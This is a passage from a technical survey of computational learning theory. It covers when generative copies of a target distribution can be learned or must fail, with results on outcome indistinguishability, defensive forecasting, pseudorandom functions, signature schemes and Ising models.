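If the class of distinguishers is small, the auditor can estimate the advantage of each one. For larger classes this takes too long. The number of circuits with s gates grows like $2^{O(s\log s)}$, so even for a thousand gates the count has thousands of digits.

The auditor can instead treat the search as a learning problem. For each sample, the auditor subtracts the copy's prediction from the outcome. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so the auditor can draw a random label of +1 or −1 whose average is that difference. For example, if the outcome is 1 and the prediction is 0.6, the difference is 0.4 and the label is +1 with probability 0.7. The average product of the label and $g_A$ is then $\Delta_A$. If $g_A$ takes only the values +1 and −1, it matches the label on a fraction $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta_A$ of the samples. A distinguisher with advantage 0.1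 therefore matches 55% of the labels, and the auditor has to find a rule that matches noticeably more than 50%.

Learning theorists call this weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means the labels need not follow any rule in the class, even approximately. "Weak" means that when some rule in the class beats guessing by a certain margin, the learner only has to beat guessing by a smaller margin.

*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) defines this formally with two thresholds. Whenever some distinguisher in the class has advantage at least ε, the auditor must return a function with advantage at least γ, where γ may be smaller than ε. The function doesn't have to come from the class. The copier then shifts its predictions by γ, and by the same argument as before, the loop makes at most $1/(4\gamma^2)$ corrections. If ε = 0.1 and the auditor guarantees only γ =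 0.01, the limit rises from 25 to 2,500. The auditor may fail occasionally, as long as its chance of failure in one round is small compared with γ².

Given such an auditor, the copier runs in time polynomial in 1/γ and the auditor's running time, and the copy is about 1/γ² times the size of the circuits that the auditor returns. Neither the running time nor the copy's size depends on the target's complexity. Even a target that no efficient algorithm could learn to predict has a copy that can be learned efficiently, provided that the copier can search the distinguishers efficiently.

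### Why the distinguishers must be learnable

Could a cleverer copier do without an auditor? Hu and colleagues show that it would still have to solve a learning problem. Suppose every function $g_A$ in the class takes only the values +1 and −1. Pick one of them in secret, call it g, and let the target give outcome 1 where g is +1 and outcome 0 where g is −1. The copy cannot predict more than 1 or less than 0, so $p^*_i-\tilde p_i$ is never negative where g is +1 and never positive where g is −1. Every error therefore has the same sign as g, and g's own distinguisher has advantage

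$$\mathbb E_i\big[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,g(i)\big]=\mathbb E_i\,|p^*_i-\tilde p_i|$$

If the copy passes, its average absolute error is at most ε. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer only where the prediction was off by at least 1/2, which can happen on at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs. With ε = 0.1, the rounded predictions match the secret rule on at least 80% of inputs. An efficient copier for the class is therefore also an efficient learner for it.

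An auditor that learns from arbitrary labels is sufficient for building a copy, but this argument shows only that a copier must be able to learn from labels that follow a rule in the class perfectly, which can be much easier. A parity rule, for example, labels an input by whether a hidden set of its bits contains an even number of ones. Anyone with correct labels can find the hidden set by solving linear equations, but if a fraction of the labels are wrong, the problem seems so hard that cryptographers have based encryption schemes on it.

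Part of the gap closes if the target can be random, as the original definition allows. Suppose the target gives outcome 1 with probability 0.9 where g is +1 and with probability 0.1 where g is −1. If the copy passes at ε = 0.1, the average of $(\tilde p_i-\tfrac12)\,g(i)$ must be at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The product is at most 0.5 where the rounded prediction agrees with g and is never positive where they disagree, so they agree on at least 60% of inputs. The copier has therefore learned something about a parity rule from labels that are wrong 10% of the time. Sample access closes more of the gap, because sample-access OI guarantees that the copy is both multiaccurate and calibrated. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a copy yields a full agnostic learner for the distinguisher class.

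The requirement also limits how broad the class can be. The class of all circuits of some polynomial size includes distinguishers with a pseudorandom function's key built in. An efficient copier that passed all of them could predict pseudorandom functions from samples, which contradicts their definition. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient copier can always find the small copy, even though one always exists.

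### Strings, positive examples and exact counts

The loop predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Hu and colleagues extend it in several ways, and these extensions show which parts of the method depend on the outcomes being yes-or-no.

A deterministic target gives the same answer every time an input is repeated, but a copy that flips a new coin each time would not. To make the copy consistent, Hu and colleagues first let it read its coin flips from an enormous random table with a separate entry for each input. They then replace the table with a pseudorandom function, so the copy stays consistent but needs only a short key.

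Efficient distinguishers cannot check some properties of a target. For instance, a target may be known to answer 1 on exactly k of its 2ⁿ inputs. A copy that uses independent coin flips will usually have a different number of ones. With a million inputs and a prediction of 1/2 for each, the count typically differs from 500,000 by about 500. Hu and colleagues build a copy that always has exactly k ones and that the distinguishers still cannot tell from the target. The copy splits the inputs into two halves, divides the k ones between them according to the estimated sum of the predictions in each, and continues splitting until the blocks are small. For ε = 0.1, a block has 128 inputs. Within each block, the copy chooses answers that contain the allotted number of ones and stay close to the predictions on average. To answer a query, the copy follows only one path of splits, so it never has to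 process all the inputs.

A copier may also see only the inputs on which the target answers 1. This setting includes copying a distribution that is uniform over some set of strings. The sampler whose bits 2, 3 and 6 always contain an even number of ones is one example. The loop still works, with an extra step that keeps the share of inputs on which the copy answers 1 close to the target's. However, the guarantee requires the set to contain a constant fraction of all strings. The copy generates an output by proposing random strings and accepting each with its predicted probability. This takes about two tries when the set contains half of all strings, but about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, which is infeasible, when it contains one string in 2¹⁰⁰. Sensible English sentences are a tiny fraction of all strings of letters, so this method would not copy a language model.

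For targets that map an input to a string of bits, Hu and colleagues run the loop separately on each output bit. The copy then passes distinguishers that check one output bit on a group of inputs, but it can fail distinguishers that compare bits. Suppose the target outputs two bits that are always equal, and no efficient algorithm can predict either one from the input. A copy that predicts 1/2 for each bit passes every efficient single-bit test, but its two bits differ half the time, so a distinguisher that checks whether they are equal has advantage 1/2.

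### How many samples the copier needs

The construction needs samples as well as computing time. Estimating the advantages of all the distinguishers in a finite class $\mathcal A$ to within about ε, with failure probability δ, takes on the order of $\log(|\mathcal A|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The simplest version of the loop draws a new batch in each round, because the current predictions depend on the earlier batches and reusing those could bias the estimates. The total is then the batch size times the number of rounds, so it grows like 1/ε⁴. For a million distinguishers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, with the hidden constants set to 1, a round takes about 1,800 samples and the whole loop about 200,000. Dwork and colleagues note that techniques from differential privacy can reduce the total by making it safe to reuse samples.

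Even a large class needs only a manageable number of samples, because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. Squaring the number of distinguishers only doubles its logarithm. A class such as the circuits of a thousand gates can therefore need a manageable number of samples but still take far too long to search.

But $\log|\mathcal A|$ can also overstate the number of samples needed, and for an infinite class it gives no bound at all. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, showed that for distinguishers without access to the copy, when the target and the distribution of inputs can be anything, the number of samples needed is the *fat-shattering dimension* of the class, up to factors polynomial in 1/ε. Inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are γ-shattered if each can be assigned a reference level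 such that, for every way of marking the inputs "above" or "below", some $g_A$ in the class is at least γ above the level on every input marked "above" and at least γ below it on every input marked "below". The dimension is the size of the largest γ-shattered set, with γ proportional to ε.

For example, each distinguisher might answer 1 when a patient is older than some threshold and the outcome is 1. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so $\log|\mathcal A|$ is infinite. But the dimension is 1, because a threshold can include or exclude any single patient, but no threshold can include the younger of two patients and exclude the older one. The number of samples therefore depends only on ε.

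A copier that is given the distribution of inputs and a class $\mathcal P$ containing the target may need fewer samples. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case by counting. Suppose $\mathcal P$ contains M targets such that, for any two of them, some distinguisher has advantage above 2ε. Then no copy can be within ε of two of these targets. For fixed inputs, the yes-or-no outcomes in n samples have at most 2ⁿ possible combinations, so the copier can produce at most 2ⁿ different copies. To succeed with probability 1 − δ on a random target among the M, it needs $2^n\ge(1-\delta)M$. For a million targets and δ = 0.1, that is at least 20 samples.

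Their upper bound comes from a different algorithm from the correction loop. It groups distinguishers that behave almost identically on all the targets in $\mathcal P$ and keeps one from each group. It then estimates how often each remaining distinguisher answers 1 on the target's data and looks for a member of $\mathcal P$ that matches all the estimates. The lower bound comes from counting targets that the distinguishers can tell apart, and the upper bound from counting distinguishers that behave differently on the targets. Hu and colleagues prove that the logarithms of the two counts agree up to factors polynomial in 1/ε and constant changes in the precision. Their results bound only the number of samples, and the search for a matching member of $\mathcal P$ may take a very long time.

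Both classes matter in this setting. Suppose the copier knows that the target always answers 0 on half of the inputs and knows nothing about the other half. If the distinguishers examine only the first half, the copier needs no samples to pass their tests. If they examine only the second half and include every possible test of it, passing is as hard as getting close to the target in total variation distance on that half.

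When the target is in $\mathcal P$, removing distinguishers from the class never increases the number of samples needed. Removing them can increase it when the target may lie outside $\mathcal P$ and the copy only has to do nearly as well as the best member of $\mathcal P$. That member may do much better against the remaining distinguishers, which raises the standard for the copy. Hu and colleagues show that the number of samples needed in this setting can be arbitrarily large even when a constant number is enough for targets in $\mathcal P$.

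### Copying a source with no fixed distribution

All these methods assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop that assumption in *Defensive Generation*. In each round t, Nature picks an input $x_t$, the copier announces a probability distribution $\mu_t$ over possible outcomes, and Nature reveals the actual outcome $y_t$. Nature may choose inputs and outcomes in any way, even to make the copier fail. After T rounds, a distinguisher compares its average answer on the real outcomes with its expected average answer on outcomes drawn from the copier's distributions. The copier succeeds if the difference between these two averages shrinks to zero as T grows, for every distinguisher in the class.

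It may seem impossible to succeed against an opponent who moves last. The approach, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005 as defensive forecasting, is to choose each prediction so that no outcome can make the accumulated errors much worse. A simple case shows how this works. Let the outcomes be 0 or 1, let $\Phi(x)$ be a list of numerical features of the input with squared length at most G, and let each distinguisher be a weighted sum of the features multiplied by the outcome. The copier keeps a running total of its errors:

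$$W_t=\sum_{s\le t}\Phi(x_s)\,(y_s-p_s)$$

If the inner product of $W_{t-1}$ and $\Phi(x_t)$ is positive, the copier predicts 1, so the new error $y_t-p_t$ is 0 or −1. Otherwise it predicts 0, and the new error is 0 or 1. Whichever outcome Nature chooses, the new term $(y_t-p_t)\Phi(x_t)$ never has a positive inner product with $W_{t-1}$, so the squared length of $W$ grows by at most $G$ per round. After $T$ rounds, the length of $W$ is at most $\sqrt{GT}$. A distinguisher with weight vector $h$ therefore has an average gap of at most $\|h\|\sqrt{G/T}$.

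This copier never estimates a probability. Suppose the outcomes are flips of a fair coin and the only feature is the constant 1. The total error is always 0 or 1, so the average prediction matches the frequency of heads to within 1/T, but every prediction differs from the true probability by 1/2. A distinguisher that sees the predictions would detect this, because only half of the rounds in which the copier predicts 1 end in outcome 1.

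Farina and Perdomo's algorithm also handles distinguishers that see the predictions. The copier draws its forecast at random from a distribution chosen so that, whatever the outcome, the accumulated error grows on average by no more than the unavoidable amount, about G per round. Earlier methods either covered only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the distinguishers one by one. The new algorithm handles infinite classes of distinguishers and more complicated outcomes, and its average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. No algorithm can improve on that rate, because chance alone would produce a gap of about that size even if the outcomes came from the copier's own distributions.

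One of their examples is predicting the next token of a text. The input $x_t$ is the whole text so far, and $\Phi(x_t)$ could be the internal representation that a fixed language model computes for it. A distinguisher gives every possible next token a score that is a linear function of these features, and reports the score of the token that actually comes next. If ‖h‖ is the length of the full list of weights, then for every such distinguisher

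$$\text{average gap}\le 4\,\|h\|\sqrt{G/T}$$

With ‖h‖ = G = 1, the bound is 0.04 after T = 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after T = 1,000,000. The vocabulary size does not appear in the bound, but the computing time per token grows polynomially with it.

The bound depends heavily on the scale of the features. If there are 768 features, each between −1 and 1, then G can be as large as 768. A distinguisher that puts a weight of 1 on one feature for one token still has ‖h‖ = 1, but the bound after a million tokens is 0.11. Reducing it to 0.004 again would take 768 million tokens. Scaling the features down does not help, because the same test then needs weights that are larger by the same factor.

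The guarantee also applies to single tokens that follow real text. After each forecast, the copier sees the true next token and uses it to adjust later forecasts. It does not have to continue a text from its own earlier outputs.

Farina and Perdomo state that their method does not guarantee closeness in statistical distance. Since Nature can choose the data arbitrarily, there may be no true distribution to compare the forecast with. Even when there is one, the forecast can be far from it, as another of their examples shows. The task is to forecast each day's rainfall in all 50 US states, and the distinguishers check the average for each state and the correlation between each pair of states, using linear functions of the weather data. The algorithm's forecast for a day puts all its probability on 51 combinations of rainfall amounts. If the true amounts vary continuously, so that no exact combination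 has positive probability, the total variation distance between the forecast and the truth is 1, the largest possible value.

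## Targets whose outputs look random

The standard example of a target that no efficient copier can copy comes from Kearns and colleagues, who built it from a pseudorandom function f with a secret key. To produce an output, the target draws a random n-bit string x and prints x followed by f(x), which is also n bits long. A small circuit that contains the key can do this and can also compute the probability of any output, which is 2⁻ⁿ if the second half is f of the first half and 0 otherwise. In practice, the AES cipher can stand in for f, because with a 128-bit key it turns each 128-bit block into another block that looks random.

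The target can be simple as well as small. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes Naor and Reingold's result that, if factoring is hard, a circuit with only five layers of gates, each outputting the majority of its inputs, can compute pseudorandom functions.

### Why no efficient copier gets close

Kearns and colleagues use an equivalent definition of pseudorandom functions, stated as an exam. An algorithm without the key first queries the function f on as many inputs as it has time for. It then chooses a new input x and receives two strings in random order, f(x) and a random string. If f is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm can identify f(x) with probability noticeably above 1/2.

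A good copier would make the exam easy. The examinee queries f on random inputs and gives the pairs to the copier. These have the same distribution as the target's outputs, so the copier cannot distinguish the two. The copier returns a generator, and the examinee runs it once to get a pair (x, y). If x is new, the examinee submits it and picks y if y is one of the two strings that come back. Otherwise it guesses. If the generator outputs a correct pair with a new x with probability q, the examinee passes with probability about 1/2 + q/2, so q must be negligible.

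Suppose a test outputs 1 if a pair is correct and its x was not among the m inputs in the copier's samples. The test outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − m/2ⁿ on the target's outputs and with probability q on the copy's. The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − m/2ⁿ − q, which is practically 1. With n = 128 and a billion samples, m/2ⁿ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Running this test requires the key, but total variation distance covers all possible tests.

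Kearns and colleagues sketched their proof for KL divergence, showing that a copy with a divergence of ℓ bits prints a new correct pair with probability at least $1/(5n\cdot 2^{\ell})$. For n = 128 and ℓ = 10, this bound is about one in 650,000, far more than the 2⁻¹²⁸ probability of guessing correctly. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) gives a full proof for total variation distance.

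Sweke and colleagues also built a version of the target whose function is pseudorandom for ordinary computers under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption in cryptography. A quantum algorithm can recover the key from random samples and then copy the target exactly. A quantum distinguisher with enough samples could use the same algorithm to find the key and check further outputs, so the target would not look random to it.

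### Random bits as a copy

A program that ignores the samples and prints 2n random bits produces a correct pair with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings are correct pairs. The target always prints a correct pair, and the total variation distance between their output distributions is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 3, the target can print 8 of the 64 possible strings, and the distance is 7/8.

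No efficient distinguisher without the key can tell this program from the target. If a truly random function R replaced f, then x followed by R(x) would be exactly 2n random bits. A distinguisher that could tell the target from random bits could therefore tell f from R, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. The argument extends to many samples as long as no x appears twice. When x repeats, the target always outputs the same second half again, but the copy almost always outputs a different one. Among a million samples with n = 128, the probability of a repeat is about 10⁻²⁷.

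If f outputs a single bit, the target prints n + 1 bits, and random bits form a correct pair half the time, so the distance falls to 1/2. (With ℓ output bits it is $1-2^{-\ell}$.) When the inputs come from outside, as in outcome indistinguishability, the corresponding copy is the earlier one, which predicts 1/2 for every input. No efficient copier gets noticeably closer than 1/2. An outcome drawn from a copy at distance d matches f(x) with probability 1 − d, so a noticeably smaller distance would mean predicting f on new inputs better than chance.

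The random copy's outputs look like the target's, but it doesn't compute the target's function. Writing it requires no samples from the target, and the same program serves for every key, even though two targets with different keys typically have almost no outputs in common. It would be good enough for generating realistic test data for software that stores or transmits the target's outputs. But if f(x) is a code that proves a message x is genuine, a customer who used the random copy to produce such codes would have practically all of them rejected.

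### Distinguishers chosen before and after the key

Any efficient distinguisher chosen without knowledge of the key fails, for nearly every key, to tell the random copy from the target. A circuit with the key built in can still tell them apart by checking f(x).

Both statements are true because the circuit depends on the key. With n-bit keys there are 2ⁿ such circuits, and someone who must choose one before learning the key will almost certainly choose the wrong one. Whether random bits count as a good copy therefore depends on whether "for every key" comes before or after "there is a distinguisher" in the definition.

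Definitions that cover all circuits up to a given size fix the target before choosing the tests. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), for example, fixes a function f and then requires a copy to pass every test with circuit complexity at most T. Once T is large enough for a circuit to compute f and compare the results, the tests include the circuit with the right key, and the random copy fails.

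If f is secure against circuits that contain facts chosen independently of the key, the random copy passes those circuits too. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) uses a circuit of this kind to prove that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn when the inputs are uniform over any set with more than polynomially many members. The proof turns a learner into a circuit that attacks the function, and writes the most favourable sample inputs into the circuit. These inputs can be chosen before the key is drawn.

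Some copy of modest size passes the circuit that contains the key, since the target's own program passes every test. But when the inputs come from outside, no efficient copier can find such a copy from samples. As the previous section explained, a copier that found one would have learned to predict f.

A copy that chooses its own x can also store samples and repeat them, and the circuit with the key will accept every one. By the usual counting argument, storing on the order of s log s/ε² samples is enough to pass every circuit with s gates on a single output. A larger circuit can contain the list of stored inputs and detect the repetition, so this copy still fails against the class of all polynomial-size circuits. It also has no answer for an x it has not stored.

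### Learning to generate and learning to predict

Pseudorandom functions were already the standard obstacle in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives labelled examples (x, f(x)) and must, with high probability, produce a program that labels most new inputs correctly. Valiant observed that pseudorandom functions make this task hard even when the inputs are uniformly random.

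Xiao asked how this task relates to generation. He called prediction "learning to appreciate", as in predicting whether a listener will like a piece of music, and generation "learning to create", as in composing new pieces in the style of a given composer.

His main theorem assumes an efficient copier that can get as close as desired, in total variation distance, to any distribution that a circuit of size n² can sample. Given such a copier, an efficient algorithm can learn to label inputs nearly as well as the best circuit of size n², provided the inputs come from an efficient sampler. (The size n² stands in for any polynomial, because padding the strings with zeros makes them longer.) So if prediction is hard for general circuits, generation is hard too. Assuming that prediction is hard is weaker than assuming that one-way functions exist, because one-way functions make prediction hard,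 but nobody has derived their existence from the hardness of prediction.

The proof turns the copier into a learner as follows:

1. The learner gives the labelled examples to the copier, which treats each example and its label as one string. The copier returns a circuit C that generates new labelled examples.
2. By the argument of Kearns and colleagues, a copier that succeeds on all small circuits defeats every candidate pseudorandom function. One-way functions then cannot exist either, so some efficient algorithm can take a circuit and a typical output and find a nearly random seed that produces that output.
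3. The learner uses this algorithm to label a new x. For instance, it can find several seeds for which C generates x and take the majority of the labels that C attaches to it.

The last step is nontrivial even with C, because C generates each example together with its label and cannot label an example that someone else supplies.

Xiao needs total variation distance in two places. First, the copier must print new correct pairs to defeat candidate pseudorandom functions, and random bits would not defeat them. Second, a rule learned from C's examples must also work on real ones. It does, because no rule's error rate can differ much between two distributions that are close in total variation distance.

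An indistinguishable copy would satisfy part of the second requirement. Once the learner has an efficient rule, comparing the rule's answer with a label is an efficient test, so the rule has about the same error rate on the copy's examples as on real ones. But the learner's rule is only compared with the best rule for C's examples, which may be far worse than the best rule for real ones. In the case of the one-bit function f and its random copy, f makes no errors on real examples, but every rule is wrong half the time on the copy's examples. A learner can therefore match the best rule for the copy and still be wrong about half of the real examples.

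Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, order several kinds of learning by strength, and they too place learning a distribution above PAC learning. Xiao points out two limits of his theorem. It needs a copier that is accurate from the start, because boosting can turn a predictor that barely beats guessing into an accurate one, but no such method is known for copiers. The restriction to efficiently sampled inputs also seems hard to remove. Xiao constructed an *oracle*, a black box that every algorithm may query, with which generation is easy but prediction is hard on some inputs that no efficient sampler produces. Most proof techniques in the field work equally well when an oracle is present, so they cannot remove the restriction.

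### Examples that are easier to generate than to label

Xiao's theorem is about the class of all small circuits. He also gave two examples of particular classes of functions for which generating is easy but predicting is hard.

In one such target, each output consists of selected bits of f(x), where f is a pseudorandom permutation and x is hidden. The same bit may appear in several positions. Because x is uniformly random and f is a permutation, f(x) is also uniformly random, so its different bits behave like independent coin flips. The copier therefore only needs to learn which positions always agree. Two positions that show different bits agree on t samples in a row with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so a modest number of samples is enough. The copier can then copy the target exactly by flipping one coin for each group of matching positions, even though predicting the same bits from x would mean breaking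 f's pseudorandomness.

The other example does show x. Let N be the product of two secret primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and label a number by whether it is a square modulo N. Telling which numbers are squares appears to be hard without the two primes. Some of the samples reveal digits of N, so the copier soon learns N. It can then choose a label first and find a number to fit, by picking a random r and printing either r² as a square or −r² as a non-square. For N = 21 and r = 2, these are 4 and 17. The remaining numbers are all non-squares, and an efficient formula recognises them. The copy's total variation distance from the target is practically 0, yet it cannot label a number that someone else picks. So even the stricter standard does not guarantee that a copy contains the function.

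This trick fails on the target of Kearns and colleagues because f stays unpredictable on inputs the algorithm chooses. Sweke and colleagues discussed whether a function unpredictable only on random inputs would be enough to make a target hard to copy, but left the question open. They also conjectured that whenever a class of functions is hard to learn, its labelled examples are hard to generate.

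Chen (2026), in *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up*, gave a counterexample that uses an oracle. The oracle computes a one-way permutation g, and the label of a string t is the parity of certain bits of the string s for which g(s) = t. Labelling most strings correctly would require inverting g. A copier instead picks s, gets t = g(s) from the oracle, and prints t with the label it computes from s. Xiao's example with squares already contradicts the conjecture in this general form if recognising squares is hard, but Chen's does not depend on a particular problem in number theory.

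*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies targets that are uniform over all strings satisfying a hidden rule. It modifies a class of rules based on pseudorandom functions so that an efficient copier can get close to every target in total variation distance. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn the same rules *online*, which means labelling inputs chosen one at a time by an opponent while making few mistakes. Building rules from pseudorandom functions therefore does not by itself make the targets hard to copy.

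Outputs can also look random without pseudorandom functions. In a *k-junta distribution*, the probability of an n-bit string depends on at most k of its bits. The earlier sampler, whose outputs have an even number of ones among bits 2, 3 and 6, is an example with k = 3. Beretta (2025), in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*, proved that learning these distributions takes as long as learning parity rules on k bits from very noisy labels, up to factors polynomial in 2ᵏ and n.

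Keeping only the strings with one of the two labels turns the parity problem into a distribution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 90% of the kept strings have the right parity on the k hidden positions, and a copy that outputs uniformly random strings is at distance 0.4. But the bits look perfectly random to anyone who leaves out one of those positions. With n = 1,000 and k = 3, there are about 166 million sets of positions to try. The fastest known algorithms take about $n^{0.8k}$ time, so the problem is hard only when k is large. Beretta's learner must output probabilities, so the equivalence does not directly rule out a copier that only generates strings.

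### Neural generators that fool every feasible discriminator

The target of Kearns and colleagues has pseudorandom outputs, and its copy is truly random. The roles can also be reversed, so that the target is truly random and the copy is pseudorandom. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. Researchers often assumed that if no feasible discriminator could do this, the generator must have learned the distribution of the data.

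Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, showed that this is false if *local* pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. For a wide range of targets, they construct a generator network of polynomial size and constant depth whose output distribution is far from the target. No polynomial-size discriminator network can tell the two apart with more than negligible advantage if the discriminator's output does not change too steeply with its input. The discriminator may be much deeper than the generator. The result holds even when another generator network could reproduce the target exactly.

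The distance here is *Wasserstein distance*. It is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two distributions, taken over all functions whose output changes by no more than their input does. Unlike total variation distance, it stays small if the copy's outputs are slightly shifted versions of the target's. A large Wasserstein distance means that the copy's outputs would have to move far, on average, to match the target's distribution.

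Suppose the target is uniform over all 1,000-bit strings, and the copy is a generator that stretches 100 random bits to 1,000. The copy can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ strings, and more than 99.999% of the target's possible outputs differ from every one of them in over 300 positions. But to tell the copy from the target, a discriminator would have to recognise the copy's relatively few strings among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

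This copy also withstands discriminators chosen after it, even if they contain its complete code. The target of Kearns and colleagues uses a single secret key for every output, so a circuit can have that key written in, whereas a pseudorandom generator uses a new secret seed for each output.

The theorem proves that such generators exist, but not whether training would ever find one. Chen and colleagues tested a candidate generator proposed by Goldreich and found that a discriminator trained by standard methods could not distinguish its output from uniform bits, though they note that a better discriminator might exist. Proving without assumptions that a generator fools even quite small discriminators would be very difficult. If the generator stretches its seed by slightly more than a constant factor, such a proof would separate the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which complexity theorists have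 been unable to do for decades.

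## Targets whose outputs can be checked

Random bits can pass for the outputs of a pseudorandom function because checking those outputs requires a secret key. When anyone can check a target's outputs, a copy must produce outputs that pass the check, so the target can be hard to copy even under the weaker standard. The simplest example uses digital signatures.

### Signed messages

A signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a public key and a matching secret key. Signing uses the secret key to turn a message into a signature. Verification takes the public key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects. Suppose a target holds a secret key and produces an output by picking a random message, signing it, and printing the public key, the message and the signature.

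A game defines the security of such a scheme. An attacker receives the public key and may request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on any other message. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning.

A distinguisher that has the copier's training samples can test an output in four steps:

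1. Compare the public key with the one in the training samples, and answer 0 if they differ. Without this step, a copy could generate its own pair of keys and sign anything.
2. Run the verification algorithm, and answer 0 if it rejects the signature.
3. Look for the message in the training samples, and answer 0 if it is there.
4. Otherwise, answer 1.

The target fails this test only if it repeats a training message, which has probability about 10⁻⁷¹ with a million samples and 256-bit messages. A copy can pass only by forging a signature. An attacker could request signatures on a million random messages, give the results to the copier and run the copy once. If the copy's output passed the test, the attacker would have a valid signature on a new message. This almost never happens if the scheme is secure, so the distinguisher's advantage is practically 1.

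One fixed program can carry out this test for every key, so it doesn't matter whether the distinguisher is chosen before or after the key. The distinguisher needs the training samples to recognize a copy that replays them, because the replayed outputs are valid. Without the samples, it can draw more outputs and look for repeats. A copy that replays a million stored messages at random has an even chance of repeating one within about 1,200 outputs, while the target practically never repeats.

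Querying the target does not help the copier. The security game already lets an attacker choose which messages the target signs, so a copier that sends it messages to sign is one such attacker. However many queries an efficient copier makes, its copy cannot sign new messages. The same holds when the inputs come from outside, as in outcome indistinguishability. The input is then a message and the outcome is its signature, so running the verification algorithm is enough to tell the copy from the target.

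This example needs no stronger assumption than the pseudorandom target did, because Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do.

Such a target can be easy to evaluate. If every message has the same number of valid signatures and the target picks among them uniformly, all valid outputs are equally likely. Anyone with the public key can compute an output's probability, which is 0 if the signature is invalid and otherwise 1 divided by the number of valid outputs. Naor's earlier separation of evaluation from generation also relies on outputs being easier to check than to produce.

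### Writing a signature check into an Ising model

Signed messages are an artificial thing to copy. Risteski and Vuong showed that the same obstacle can occur in Ising models, which physicists and statisticians have studied for decades. An Ising model gives each string x of n spins, each +1 or −1, a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_i h_ix_i\Big)$$

A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ makes spins i and j tend to take the same value, and a negative one makes them tend to take opposite values. The bias $h_i$ pushes spin i towards +1 or −1.

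To encode a signature check, Risteski and Vuong write the verification algorithm as a circuit of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The model has one spin for every input bit and one for every gate. The couplings must make it very unlikely that a gate's spin disagrees with its inputs, even though each coupling involves only two spins. This is possible because, for inputs a and b and output c, all 0 or 1, the expression

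$$ab-2(a+b)(1-c)+3(1-c)$$

is 0 when c is the correct output and at least 1 when it is not, and it multiplies at most two variables together. If the exponent contains a large negative multiple of this penalty for every gate, nearly all the probability falls on strings in which every gate is correct.

Strong biases then fix the spins that hold the public key and set the circuit's final output to "accept". The resulting distribution is uniform, up to an exponentially small error, over valid pairs of messages and signatures for that key. Sampling from the model therefore means producing random signed messages.

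The couplings are the same for every key and the biases depend only on the public key, so an attacker can compute all of them. A copier therefore gains nothing from receiving the model's exact parameters. With the target of Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, anyone with a circuit for the function can copy the target exactly.

The proof also requires that the signer's replies can serve as training samples for the copier. The signer must therefore choose uniformly among a message's valid signatures, and every message must have the same number of them. Otherwise the Ising model would assign higher probability to messages with more signatures, and the replies would not follow the model's distribution.

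### Just past the spectral threshold

The couplings in this first model are very strong, and strongly coupled Ising models were already known to be difficult. Risteski and Vuong then show that models with much weaker couplings can also be hard to copy. They measure coupling strength by the *spectral width*, the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the coupling matrix J. Earlier algorithms efficiently copy any Ising model with spectral width below 1 from samples. Risteski and Vuong prove that for every constant γ above 1, there are models with spectral width between 1 and γ that no efficient copier can copy. The total coupling and bias at each spin of these models also stay below a constant, so an efficient algorithm can estimate their parameters from samples.

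In a simple model where n spins all have coupling β/n with one another, the spectral width is β. When β is below 1, about half the spins point each way, but when it is above 1, a majority lines up in one direction, with both directions equally likely. At β = 1.1, typically about 75% of the spins point the same way.

A large group of spins with β slightly above 1 can therefore store one bit in the direction of its majority. Risteski and Vuong replace each spin of the original model with such a group, and each strong coupling between two spins with many weak links between their groups. Each string of majorities then has the same probability as the matching string of original spins, to within 4%.

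An error of 4% per sample would add up over a large training set. The attacker in the proof avoids this by randomly discarding some of the signed messages, with probabilities chosen to correct the error, and then filling in the blocks of spins around the rest. On average, the attacker keeps at least about 90% of the messages, and the copier needs only about half of them.

If the first Ising model has m spins, the second has on the order of m¹², ignoring logarithmic factors. With the hidden constants set to 1, that is 10³⁶ spins for m = 1,000, and a real verification circuit has far more than 1,000 gates. The theorem shows where efficient copying stops being possible in general, but it gives no example of an Ising model of practical size that is hard to copy.

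### Memorizing or hallucinating

A copier for these models can fail in two ways. Let X be its training samples and y the string it outputs. Let Ψ be the map that reads the message from a string by taking the majority in each message block, and let Λ be the set of strings that encode an invalid signature. For a randomly drawn key, every efficient copier satisfies

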